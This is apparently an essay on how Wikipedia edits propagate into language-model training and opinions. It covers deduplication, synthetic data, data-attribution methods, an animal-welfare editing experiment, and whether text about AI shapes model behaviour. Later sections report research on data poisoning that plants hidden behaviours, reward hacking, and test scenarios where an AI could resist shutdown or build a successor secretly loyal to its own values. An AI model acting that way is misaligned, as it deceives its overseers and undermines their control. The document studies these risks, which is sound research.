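Comparing the article with the whole corpus may understate its direct influence, since recipes and football reports probably have little effect on what a model says about AI. Suppose that one token in 100,000, or 150 million in total, concerns AI risk. The article's 30,000 tokens would be 0.02 percent of those. This is still a small fraction, and the rest would include research papers, news stories and forum posts from every side of the debate.

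The fraction is larger for narrow subjects. If the corpus held only 3 million tokens about an organization, three passes over a 5,000-token article on it would supply half a percent of them. A dominant editor therefore probably has more direct influence on what a model learns about a little-known group or person than about AI risk in general. Neither estimate shows whether the model's answers would change, because only experiments can show how much text it takes to change them.

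### Copies and translations

Wikipedia's license allows other websites to republish its articles, and many do. If a hundred of these copies, or mirrors, got into the example corpus and the model trained on each once, the article's share would rise from 2 billionths to about 69 billionths.

Deduplication prevents most of this, since it could reduce a hundred mirrors of a page to one. Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates from their web pages in three steps. They first deleted exact copies, which were 67 percent of the pages, and then near-copies, which were 23 percent of the rest. Finally, they removed repeated passages of at least 500 bytes (about 80 words), keeping at least one copy of each.

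Olmo 3's developers compared web pages with each other to remove near-copies, keeping the page that had been online most recently. They did not compare these pages with the Wikipedia files, which came from a separate source. The training data could therefore include both Wikipedia's March 2023 text of an article and a mirror site's 2024 text of the same article.

Developers who start with the same corpus may also clean it differently. *SwaFlow* used a version of Olmo 3's web data in which repeated passages were marked for removal but not removed. This affected 14.3 percent of the pages but only 1.6 percent of the text, so it probably made little difference.

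Short quotations, paraphrases and translations can escape deduplication because the software compares wording. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes using a language model to translate web pages from nine languages into English. If volunteers had translated an English wiki article into German, a copy on a German site could be translated back into English with different wording and escape deduplication. Droste and colleagues included German text translated from English web pages. Translation in either direction can therefore carry a slant from text in one language into a model meant for another.

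### Filters that use Wikipedia as a model of good text

Developers use quality filters to decide which web pages to keep, and they trained some early filters using Wikipedia as an example of good writing. OpenAI trained GPT-3's filter to distinguish high-quality texts, including Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages. Meta's filter for LLaMA kept only pages resembling those that Wikipedia articles cite.

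Such filters favor web pages that resemble an encyclopedia or the sources Wikipedia's editors prefer, but they don't add copies of the article on AI risk. One article has far too few citations to change the filter, so an editor who dominates it gains almost no influence this way. A site-wide preference could matter more. If editors across Wikipedia cite newspapers and reject blogs, a filter like LLaMA's might discard many of the blog posts in which people argue about AI risk.

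This effect may be weaker in newer corpora. Olmo 3's developers trained their filter to recognize good writing using conversations with AI assistants and a collection of plain-language explanations, rather than Wikipedia. They then repeated the best-rated web pages up to seven times. A well-written news story that takes its account of AI risk from Wikipedia could therefore appear seven times in the training data, while the Wikipedia article appears less than once on average.

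### Late training stages

Wikipedia's share often rises toward the end of pretraining, when developers switch from varied text to text they consider better. *Nemotron 3 Nano* lists Wikipedia among the high-quality sources that dominate the last 6 percent of a 25-trillion-token run. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes the same change for the last 20 percent of training. The learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the parameters, usually falls during these stages. Droste and colleagues put their best data in this part of training because they expect the model to retain data best while the rate is falling.

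Developers also turn articles into new text, which the shares in the table mostly leave out. For Olmo 3, a language model wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, and these made up 3 percent of the 100 billion tokens in the second training stage. That is about 70 times Wikipedia's share in the first stage, and the 3 billion tokens are slightly more than all the Wikipedia and Wikibooks text that the developers used in pretraining.

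*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports an experiment in which the developers extracted factual statements from Wikipedia articles and had a language model turn each one into a question. They added the questions to the last 100 billion tokens of a test run. The model's accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that they had converted to multiple choice, rose from 40.24 to 50.16 percent. Text derived from Wikipedia can thus have a large effect on at least factual recall when added late in training, though the experiment did not measure the model's opinions.

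Turning articles into questions could also make a disputed claim look more settled. The article on existential risk gives 2040 as the year by which most surveyed researchers expected AGI, although the survey's main result is 2047. A program might turn the article's sentence into the question "By what year did most AI researchers expect AGI?" with 2040 as the only correct answer. The model would then be trained to give that date, with no hint that it depends on how one defines AGI.

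The most extreme example is SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 million pieces of text generated from only 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles, or more than 1,300 pieces per article. Droste and colleagues used 60 billion English tokens of it and planned two passes, which is about 2 million training tokens per source article. Five passes over a 10,000-token article would supply only 50,000. If an article on AI risk is among the sources, SYNTH could therefore supply about 40 times as many training tokens as the article itself. Only about one percent of English Wikipedia articles can be in the set, so whether it includes any on AI risk needs to be checked.

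Soofi S also trained on Nvidia's rewritten Wikipedia articles, so its 0.2 percent share for Wikipedia is a minimum. An estimate that counts only exact copies of an article will be too low.

### Journalists, scholars and circular sourcing

People who read Wikipedia can spread its claims in their own words. The economists Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley tested this in a randomized experiment, reported in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2018). They had new articles written on scientific topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover, then put a random half online and held back the rest. The wording of later journal papers was closer to the articles put online than to those held back. Thompson and Hanley estimated that Wikipedia influences about one in every 300 words in related scientific papers.

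Random selection makes this result convincing. Without it, the journal papers and the Wikipedia articles might have been similar only because both described the same new research. But the experiment added whole articles on subjects that Wikipedia had missed. It did not test whether a slanted sentence spreads from an existing article, or whether Wikipedia has as much influence on papers about AI risk, which scholars can read about in many other places.

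In circular sourcing, publications repeat a wiki's claim and the wiki then cites them as sources. This can amplify the claim by creating more text that contains it. If a model trains three times on a 30-token wiki sentence, that sentence supplies 90 tokens. If 50 news stories each devote 100 tokens to the same claim, and the model trains on each story once, they supply another 5,000. Deduplication won't remove the stories, because each journalist words the claim differently.

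Second, a claim supported by a newspaper article is harder to delete because Wikipedia's rules favor published sources. It is therefore likely to stay on the page longer and appear in more dumps. Unlike in the LessWrong dispute, the editor who added the claim may have had no contact with anyone who repeated it.

Fifty stories with a single origin may look like 50 independent confirmations to a human reader, and the training text gives a model no better way to tell. A researcher can check the dates and rule out the wiki as the origin if the claim appeared in outside publications first. If it appeared on the wiki first, the later publications may have copied it or relied on the same interview or report as the wiki's editor.

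Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, tracked words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "additionally", in Wikipedia articles from 2018 to 2025. They estimated that models had influenced about 1 percent of the text in some categories, although the figure varied with the words they chose. Some of what a model learned from Wikipedia may therefore return there in an editor's draft and then enter the next model's training data. The effect is small so far, but the researchers expect it to grow.

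### Learned text and live web search

A model can also repeat a Wikipedia article that it never learned. Many AI assistants search the web when a user asks a question, copy passages from the results into the model's input, and have the model answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so the article doesn't carry over to the next conversation unless the assistant retrieves it again.

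An article that made up two billionths of a model's training data might make up half of its input if a search returns it along with a few shorter pages. A slanted article could therefore sway an answer when it is retrieved, even if it had no measurable effect in training.

Live search and training also differ in timing. With live search, an edit can affect answers as soon as the search system picks it up, and a revert can end that effect just as quickly. An edit included in a training dump may affect a model for as long as people use it, but an edit made a day after the dump has no effect until a developer makes a new copy. Search may also preserve more context. Depending on how the system extracts the page, the model may receive the dispute notice and citations, and users often get a link they can use to check the article.

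Researchers who want to know what a model learned from Wikipedia should turn off web search before questioning it. If they can't turn it off, they can ask about a passage that editors added after the model's training data ended. A model that repeats the passage's distinctive wording almost certainly found it online. Asking about a deleted passage is less conclusive, because a search may still find the old text on a mirror.

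## What happens when a model is trained on one group's wiki edits

One article makes up so little of a modern corpus that arithmetic alone can't show whether it changes a model. Brazilek and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning small language models on passages that animal-welfare advocates had added to Wikipedia and measuring the effects. By their account, it was the first such test of a real Wikipedia editing campaign. The experiment bears on whether a few editors can change a model, though the passages have nothing to do with AI risk.

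Much of the evidence comes from data attribution, a way of estimating which training documents most affected a given output. Some attribution methods are far more reliable than others.

### Influence functions

The surest way to find out what a document did to a model is to train the model again without it, but that takes a whole training run for each document. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to estimate the result without retraining. They borrowed the influence function from statistics. It gives the rate at which a model's loss on a test text q changes as a training document z gets slightly more weight:

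I(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) lists, for each parameter, how quickly the loss on z would change if that parameter increased. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. If z and q have similar gradients, training on z usually lowers the loss on q too, and the influence is negative. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the current parameters. In directions where it curves sharply, moving the parameters would quickly raise the loss on other documents, so training on z can't move them far.

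Suppose a model has one parameter, the gradient is −0.4 for the document and −0.5 for the test text, and H is 2. The influence is −(−0.5) × ½ × (−0.4), or −0.1. Removing one of n documents changes its weight by −1/n, so removing this one from a set of 1,000 would raise the loss on the test text by about 0.0001. If H were 20, the effect would be a tenth as large.

Documents that the model predicts badly tend to produce larger gradients and so influence it more. A wiki passage that repeats what the model has already learned will therefore have little effect on it.

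The formula assumes that training has found the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Some simple models meet this assumption, and Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched real retraining for one that recognized handwritten digits. Language models don't meet it, and they have so many parameters that H, which has a row and a column for each one, is too large to calculate exactly.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply the formula to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that influence was spread over many passages, which suggests that a model's typical behavior doesn't come from memorizing a handful of them. A slanted article would then usually be one contributor among many. But the researchers could search only a fraction of the training data, and they warn that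 influence functions are poor at predicting the effect of actually retraining a neural network.

### TrackStar and MAGIC

Brazilek and colleagues used two newer methods. The first, TrackStar, comes from Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. It scores a document by how similar its gradient is to that of the question and answer:

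score(z, q) = Ḡ(z) · Ḡ(q)

Here Ḡ is the gradient after several adjustments. The program scales down the gradient values for parameters whose gradients are usually large, compresses the gradient to about 65,000 numbers, reduces the part shared by all questions of the same type, and scales the result to a length of 1. The score therefore runs from −1 for opposite gradients to 1 for identical ones.

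Researchers can store the compressed gradients once and reuse them for any question. Chang and colleagues did this for all 365 million passages they had used to train an 8-billion-parameter model, and the gradients took up 87 terabytes.

The researchers then compared TrackStar with an ordinary keyword search on 5,415 factual questions. Keyword search was better at finding text that stated the fact, with such a passage in its top ten results for 84.5 percent of questions, compared with 51.5 percent for TrackStar. But when the researchers trained the model for one more step on each passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for those from keyword search. A passage can affect an answer without stating it. For example, TrackStar's top result for a question about one man's native language was a passage saying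 that he was born in Amsterdam. Other results were plainly noise, such as a podcast announcement for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, follow the whole training run instead of examining only the finished model. They give each document a weight wᵢ, normally 1, and treat the final loss on a question as a function f of all the weights. The calculation has four steps:

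1. Train the model, saving enough information to reconstruct its state at every step.
2. Calculate how the loss on the question depends on the final parameters.
3. Go back through the run one step at a time, working out how each document in the batch affected the loss through that update.
4. Add up each document's effects.

The total for document i is ∂f/∂wᵢ, the rate at which the loss changes with its weight. The predicted change from removing a set of documents S is then

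Δf ≈ −Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ, summed over the documents in S.

The prediction applies to one particular model, with fixed starting parameters and a fixed order of training data. It gets less accurate as more documents are removed, because the true effect isn't linear.

Answering each question with MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explores a way to handle many questions together. MAGIC also requires the model's intermediate states, which companies seldom release. Outsiders can therefore use it on Meta's Llama models only for fine-tuning that they do themselves (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, *Bergson*, 2026).

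Brazilek and colleagues ran both methods using the free software Bergson. To compare methods, Bergson's developers fine-tuned a small model, GPT-2, on Wikipedia text. They retrained it 400 times with different documents left out and checked how well each method had predicted the order of the resulting losses. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

| Method | What it examines | Agreement with retraining | Main cost |
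|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC influence function | Finished model | 0.26 | A gradient for every document considered |
| TrackStar | Finished model | 0.18 | A gradient for every document, stored for reuse |
| MAGIC | Whole training run | 0.98 | Three to five training runs per question |

MAGIC's high score applies to short runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic problems. Agreement with retraining was only about 0.2 over a full run of 30,518 steps, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 over stretches of 100 steps in a somewhat larger model. The rankings of individual blocks of text also changed almost completely when the researchers changed the random seed, which sets the order of the training data among other things, but patterns for whole categories of text carried over. An auditor should therefore trust MAGIC more on the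 combined effect of an editor's passages than on which single passage mattered most.

### The animal-welfare experiment

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to articles about restaurant chains, supermarkets, politicians and other subjects. Brazilek and colleagues say that the edits are factual and follow Wikipedia's policies, but deliberately bring animal welfare to the fore. The group had made 125 edits on 115 pages. From these, the researchers built two sets of text:

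- **72 sections.** They paired 36 welfare sections with 36 other sections from the same 31 articles, such as a company's history or finances.
- **236 documents.** They combined 118 of the advocates' passages with 118 random chunks of ordinary Wikipedia text.

They also wrote 80 questions about animal welfare, such as what a supermarket's welfare policy is, and 90 general questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores the supermarket has.

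The researchers first used TrackStar to compare the 72 sections with the questions, using an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. The advocates' sections made up 68 percent of the top five results for the welfare questions and 52 percent for the general questions, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. In the top fifteen, the shares were 64 and 48 percent, a similar gap.

For MAGIC, the researchers fine-tuned a smaller Llama, with 1 billion parameters, on the 236 documents. They used LoRA, which reduces the compute needed by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The model went through the documents once, four at a time, for a total of 59 steps. They repeated this with five random seeds. In all five runs, the ten most influential documents for the welfare questions came from the advocates. For the general questions, four to six of the top ten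 did.

The passages that most consistently ranked highest had specific commitments and dates. One described a restaurant group's promise to phase out eggs from caged hens and a charity's complaint that progress was slow. Brief statements of a politician's position usually ranked low.

The researchers checked MAGIC's predictions by removing five different subsets of documents in each run and retraining. MAGIC predicted the order of the five results correctly in all ten runs, five for each set of questions. The reported probability of this happening by chance in one run is less than 1 in 10²³, which can't be right if the test compares five results, because five results have only 120 possible orders. Ten perfect matches are still very unlikely to be luck.

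Finally, they trained one copy of the small Llama on only the advocates' 118 passages and another on only the 118 ordinary ones, then measured each copy's perplexity on both kinds of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Text | Before fine-tuning | After the advocates' text | After the ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 11.9 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| Ordinary Wikipedia | 15.5 | 16.1 | 11.4 |

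Brazilek and colleagues report that training on the advocates' text reduced perplexity on welfare text by 32 percent. This compares a perplexity of 8.4 with 12.4 for the model trained on ordinary text, which had become slightly worse at predicting welfare text than the original model, at 11.9. The original model is the better baseline for measuring what the advocates' text added, and it gives a slightly smaller reduction of about 29 percent.

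A more serious weakness of the perplexity test is that the researchers may have tested each model on passages it had trained on. The abstract describes the welfare text as "held-out", meaning that the model had not trained on it. But the researchers describe no passages set aside for testing, and they write that each model improved on "its own training content". If they did test on training passages, some of the improvement may be memorization. A model that has memorized a passage about one supermarket may be no better at predicting a new passage about another.

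### Topic, framing and authorship

The experiment shows that text on animal welfare affects how a model handles the subject. It doesn't show that the writer's identity or views mattered, because no comparison text covered animal welfare. A welfare section by an industry group, or a balanced one by an editor with no connection to either side, might also have outranked a section on store locations.

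The TrackStar result is especially weak evidence that the advocates' edits had already changed Llama. TrackStar compares gradients in a finished model, and it scores a passage even if the model never trained on it. The 68 percent figure therefore shows only that text and questions on the same subject push the model in similar directions.

Brazilek and colleagues respond to one version of this objection. They argue that if the advocates' passages scored well only because they were longer or better written, they should also have dominated the general questions, and they didn't. This check is sensible but less conclusive than it seems, because the comparison sections covered matters such as company history and store locations, and some of the general questions asked about those matters. A method that responds to subject matter should have favored the comparison sections on these questions, but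 the result was close to an even split. The advocates' sections may therefore have had some general advantage that made up for their less relevant subject matter.

The MAGIC comparison used random Wikipedia text, which makes the contrast in subject matter even greater. The researchers wanted a clear separation between the two groups, so they chose random text over earlier versions of the same articles, which would have named the same companies and covered some of the same topics. They acknowledge that a future study could use welfare text by other authors to test whether the advocates' framing mattered.

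That study would need at least three versions of each passage, all with the same length and main facts: one by the advocates, one by editors outside the campaign, and one that gives more space to the companies' replies. If models trained on the three versions gave the same answers, the framing would have made no difference. For AI risk, a researcher could compare a dominant editor's account of the extinction debate with an account by several editors who disagree.

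The researchers disclose that they belong to animal-welfare research organizations, and the paper lists Gnauck's affiliation as Pro-Animal Wikipedians, the group whose edits it tests. They say they don't advocate any particular editorial content, but they present Wikipedia editing as a cheap way for advocacy groups to influence AI, so they have an interest in finding that it works. That is a reason for someone independent to repeat the experiment, and the researchers offer their data and models on request.

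### From predicting text to answering questions

Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how well a model predicts text, not what a chatbot says in conversation, which can be very different.

*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2026) measured both perplexity and factual recall on very similar material. The researchers used LoRA to train three models, including a 1-billion-parameter Llama, on up-to-date versions of 9,171 Wikipedia pages, and quizzed them about 100 people and places after each pass. Perplexity fell steadily, but the models repeatedly learned facts and then forgot them. In a 100-pass run on the main pages, the small Llama's recall peaked between the third and fifth passes and then collapsed, while its perplexity kept falling before leveling off.

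Recall was much better when the models could read the relevant page while answering. The small Llama then scored 62 percent on frequently mentioned subjects and 58 percent on rare ones, compared with at best 50 and 33 percent from training alone. An advocate's edit may therefore affect answers more through live search than through training, particularly on obscure subjects.

Attribution can also start from a model's answers instead of a fixed text. Quirke and colleagues describe a procedure in which the model answers a question several times, a second model scores each answer for the behavior being studied, and software traces the scores back to the training data. In the welfare experiment, this would show whether the advocates' passages made the answers more critical of a company. The second model's own biases could distort the scores, so people would need to check a sample of them.

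### The dilution argument

Brazilek and colleagues argue that their result already applies to the most advanced commercial models, because those models have also trained on Wikipedia. They estimate that the effect in such a model is only two to five times weaker than in their experiment. They start with the amount of training data, which they put at 15 trillion tokens for an advanced model and about 1 trillion for their small one. They then divide by 3 because developers give Wikipedia extra weight, and by 3 again because models go through it several times:

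15 trillion / (3 × 3 × 1 trillion) ≈ 1.7

The second division is doubtful because Wikipedia's extra weight usually already includes the repetition. Without that division, the answer is 5. For a corpus that gives Wikipedia no extra weight, such as Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, the answer is 15.

A bigger problem is that the calculation compares two pretraining runs, but the measured effects came from fine-tuning. The advocates' work made up half of the fine-tuning documents in the MAGIC test and all of them in the perplexity test. If the 118 passages average 300 tokens and each is used three times in a pretraining run of 15 trillion tokens, they make up about 7 billionths of the text, a share some 70 million times smaller than the half used in the MAGIC test.

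The effect does not necessarily shrink by the same factor, since a model can learn from a document that makes up a tiny share of its training data. But no experiment supports the estimate of two to five either. A researcher could test it by mixing the passages into increasing amounts of ordinary text and measuring how quickly the effect fades.

One of the researchers' other reasons to expect a lasting effect is that news stories, press releases and campaign reports carry the same information as the Wikipedia passages. This repetition might well strengthen the model's associations, but it weakens the case that the edits caused them. If a supermarket's broken promise was widely reported, a model could have learned about it without the advocates' edits.

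They also point out that the edits appear in articles about well-known companies, which may lead a model to associate those companies with animal welfare. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because they trained the models on the advocates' passages without the surrounding articles.

### How many documents it takes

Other experiments better indicate how much text a model needs to learn something. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) reports that models with up to 176 billion parameters answered factual questions more accurately when more of their pretraining documents mentioned the subject and the answer together. The relationship was causal. Larger models did better on rarely mentioned facts, but they would have had to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on the rarest.

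In *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), small models rarely learned a fact from eight or fewer exposures, and reached moderate recall after somewhere between 10 and 100. For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts, such as the existence of a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and added up to 1,000 differently worded documents per fact in each language to the pretraining data. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 20 to 40 would help about as much as going from 200 to 400.

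A fact found only in one Wikipedia article falls below these levels in many training runs. Soofi S's first training stage included each article about four times, and Olmo 3's pretraining covered less than one full pass. A small model might never learn such a fact, but a larger one might learn it, especially if other websites repeat it or the developer turns the article into practice questions.

Gaber and colleagues also found that facts a model learns in one language hardly transfer to another. In a small English–Arabic model, training on a fact in one language helped 0.9 percent as much as training on it in the language of the question. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9 percent. Slanted articles in a captured edition such as the former Croatian Wikipedia would therefore probably have little effect on a model's English answers, unless a developer had the articles translated.

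One finding seems to support Brazilek and colleagues. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), including researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, planted a narrow hidden behavior in models of different sizes. This took nearly the same number of documents for a model with 600 million parameters as for one with 13 billion, although the larger model had trained on far more ordinary text. In this case, the effect depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the corpus.

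The result may not extend to opinions on AI risk. A hidden behavior of this kind appears only in unusual circumstances, so training on ordinary text does little to remove it. But what a model learns about whether AI will probably escape human control depends on thousands of documents that support, qualify or reject that claim. The closest parallel in a wiki would be a claim about an obscure person or organization that nobody else has written about. A few passages might be enough to teach a model that claim, even in a very large corpus.

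### Wikipedia's slant and models' slant

On widely discussed subjects, the overall balance of the corpus may matter more than any single source. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the positions that documents took on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, with the positions of models trained on those documents. The two were strongly correlated (0.88), and the pattern was already present in most of the models before post-training. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3.

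Eight issues are too few for a precise estimate, and the correlation doesn't prove that the documents caused the models' positions. The researchers didn't examine Wikipedia's contribution separately.

In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, Rozado (2024) looked for a link with Wikipedia in particular. He used a language model to rate how positively English Wikipedia articles used 1,628 political terms, mostly the names of public figures and institutions. The articles tended to be more negative about figures on the right than about those on the left, but this pattern was absent for American think tanks and negligible for British members of parliament. The Signpost (2024), the Wikipedia volunteers' newspaper, notes that the report's publisher, the Manhattan Institute, is a conservative think tank.

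Rozado then examined word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent how a word is used. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar embeddings, so a politician's name may lie closer to positive words or to negative ones. Rozado calculated embeddings from Wikipedia's text and compared them with OpenAI's. Names close to positive words in one set tended to be close to them in the other, with a mild to moderate correlation. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports the same lean in chatbots' own writing, which was more positive about left-of-center public figures than about right-of-center ones.

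Rozado argues that the influence most likely runs from Wikipedia to the models, because Wikipedia is far older and the models were trained on it. This rules out influence in the other direction, but Rozado concedes that the two could share a common cause. For example, Wikipedia's editors and OpenAI's models both draw on newspapers. If the newspapers are more positive about some politicians, Wikipedia and the models could each pick up that lean independently.

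Rozado also notes that models seem to show strong political preferences only after post-training, although these are hard to measure at earlier stages. Ceron and colleagues, however, found such preferences before post-training. If Rozado is right, the people who design post-training may have much more influence over a model's opinions than Wikipedia's editors do.

Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok, shows that a model's output can depart from Wikipedia's slant. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four language models, including Grok, judge 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government. All four rated Grokipedia less neutral. Both encyclopedias were favorable to politicians overall, but Grokipedia particularly favored those on the economic right, while Wikipedia favored social liberals. Some early Grokipedia articles copied Wikipedia's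 text, so Grok had access to it. Other training data, post-training or xAI's instructions probably outweighed any political lean Grok had picked up from Wikipedia.

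## How text about AI changes what a model says and expects of itself

Unlike an article about a politician, an article about AI describes the kind of system that the model is. After training on a claim that advanced AI systems will resist being switched off, a model might repeat the claim, predict that it would resist too, or resist in a test. Any of these effects can occur without the others.

### Three kinds of self-knowledge

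Model self-knowledge can mean facts about the model, predictions of its own conduct, or its stated views on AI risk. Researchers can check the facts, such as which company developed the model and when its training data ends, against the developer's records. They can check a prediction, such as "I would accept being shut down", by testing the model in a situation where it could avoid shutdown. A stated view, such as a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction, has no known right answer, so researchers can only compare it with a reference, such as a survey of experts.

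Wikis probably affect a model's self-description, stated views and behavior to different degrees. Developers collect most of a pretraining corpus before the model exists, so the corpus mainly describes earlier models, and what a model learns about itself from it is largely inferred from those predecessors. Developers can correct simple mistakes, such as the wrong company name, in post-training. An article on existential risk bears most directly on stated views, because it summarizes the arguments that users are likely to ask about. It contains much less about what an AI should do when an engineer is about to replace it.

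### From statements about AI to expectations about itself

Pretraining produces a text predictor with no fixed identity. If a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", the model predicts how a text like that would continue, and it has learned about many kinds of AI, from helpful software to murderous robots. A simplified way to write this is

P(action) = Σₖ P(character k) · P(action | character k)

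where the sum covers the characters that the model might portray. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.3 to an untrustworthy AI that lies 90 percent of the time and 0.7 to a reliable one that lies 5 percent of the time. The chance of a lie is 0.27 + 0.035, or about 31 percent. If further training reduces the untrustworthy character's weight to 0.1, the chance falls to 13.5 percent, although neither character has changed. A real model contains no such tidy list, but the formula shows how descriptions of AI could affect conduct without giving the model any instructions.

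In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of good and bad behavior that a model draws on when it plays a character. They suggest that text about AI shapes this mix through out-of-context learning, in which a model picks up a statement during training and applies it later in a different setting. For example, a model might train on articles stating that an assistant called Marlow always answers in verse. If a user later calls the model Marlow and it answers in verse, though nothing in the conversation mentions verse, it has applied the statement to itself.

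Models can make surprisingly long inferences of this kind. In a 2026 podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans discussed a model trained on harmless-looking personal details, such as a favorite soup and composer. The model inferred that they were Adolf Hitler's and began to identify as him. That training covered one person's tastes, whereas a wiki article describes AI systems in the third person, so a model has less reason to apply the description to itself.

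*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence from a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In a fictional scenario where an AI could sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, think that safety training had attached good behavior partly to the Claude character, and that under other names the model relied more on what it had learned about AIs in general.

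### Self-fulfilling misalignment and its critics

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers or users don't want. In March 2025, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in an essay that text that predicts misaligned AI might help produce it. A model that learns to predict a blog post about why powerful models will have bad goals might become more likely to adopt them. Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment and proposed measuring it in existing models, then testing remedies on small models before any company tried them at scale.

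Self-fulfilling misalignment is an awkward idea for people who write about AI risk, since it implies that their warnings could contribute to the danger. Some of them feared that opponents would use the idea to dismiss the warnings altogether. Turner told Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that it was still "pretty hypothetical."

Readers told the AI Futures Project that it should not publish scenarios like its *AI 2027*, in which misaligned AI takes over. The group replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that predictions of misalignment can make a model misaligned, but only if they are extremely prominent in the training data and developers do little afterward to counteract their effect. It cites an experiment on reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Some of the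 tendency to reward hack remained after training that taught the model only how to format its answers, but the tendency dropped steeply after every kind of post-training that dealt with the model's behavior.

The group has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its argument is testable. If the argument is right, ordinary amounts of text about AI should make little difference after post-training.

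According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Evan Hubinger notes that the problem may become far worse when models begin to think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because what people have written about such AIs is much more negative. Post-training would then have to overcome worse expectations. Researchers can't test this on current models. The possibility may matter for Wikipedia, whose article on existential risk now opens with superintelligence.

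### Four models with different reading about AI

Tice and colleagues carried out the first controlled test of the idea in pretraining. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer or better text, a stage called midtraining. The models differed in what this text contained about AI:

- **Unfiltered:** the text as it was.
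- **Filtered:** the same text without the documents that a keyword filter had flagged as being about AI. The researchers filled the gap by repeating other documents.
- **Misalignment added:** the unfiltered text plus 5.5 billion tokens of machine-written documents in which AIs choose harmful actions.
- **Alignment added:** the unfiltered text plus a similar amount in which AIs face the same choices and act well.

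The added documents made up about 1 percent of the training text. Their formats included research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and plot summaries.

To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios based on writing about AI safety. In each, an AI chooses between two actions, and the misaligned one would help it survive, gain resources or keep its goals. In a scenario based on *AI 2027*, the AI designs its own successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' specification, or build one that is loyal to the AI's own values and only appears to follow the specification.

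Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, blog posts and podcasts (the Article questions). The researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for every Article question. The other 1,503 came from textbook chapters and had no matching documents, so these questions tested whether the effect spread to new scenarios. Small models often favor whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked each question in eight formats, including both orders of the answers.

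The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The models in the last two columns had been post-trained and told to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Model | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
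| Misalignment added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Alignment added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Before post-training, the filtered model made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one on both sets of questions, which suggests that ordinary web text about AI makes such choices more likely. But the filter also removed neutral and favorable text about AI, so the comparison can't show whether gloomy predictions, fiction, or something else was responsible.

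The increase from 45 to 51 percent is weak evidence that stories of misaligned AI make a model worse. A model that picked at random would score 50 percent, so the misalignment documents may only have made the choices less consistent. The documents had no effect on the Textbook questions.

The alignment documents had a much larger effect, which carried over to the Textbook questions. However, these questions partly resembled the others. One model wrote both sets in the same format, and both covered familiar AI safety themes, such as deception and the pursuit of power. The result shows that the trained model learned more than the answers to particular questions. It doesn't show how the trained model would behave on a long task with real tools, which the researchers say models of this size can't handle.

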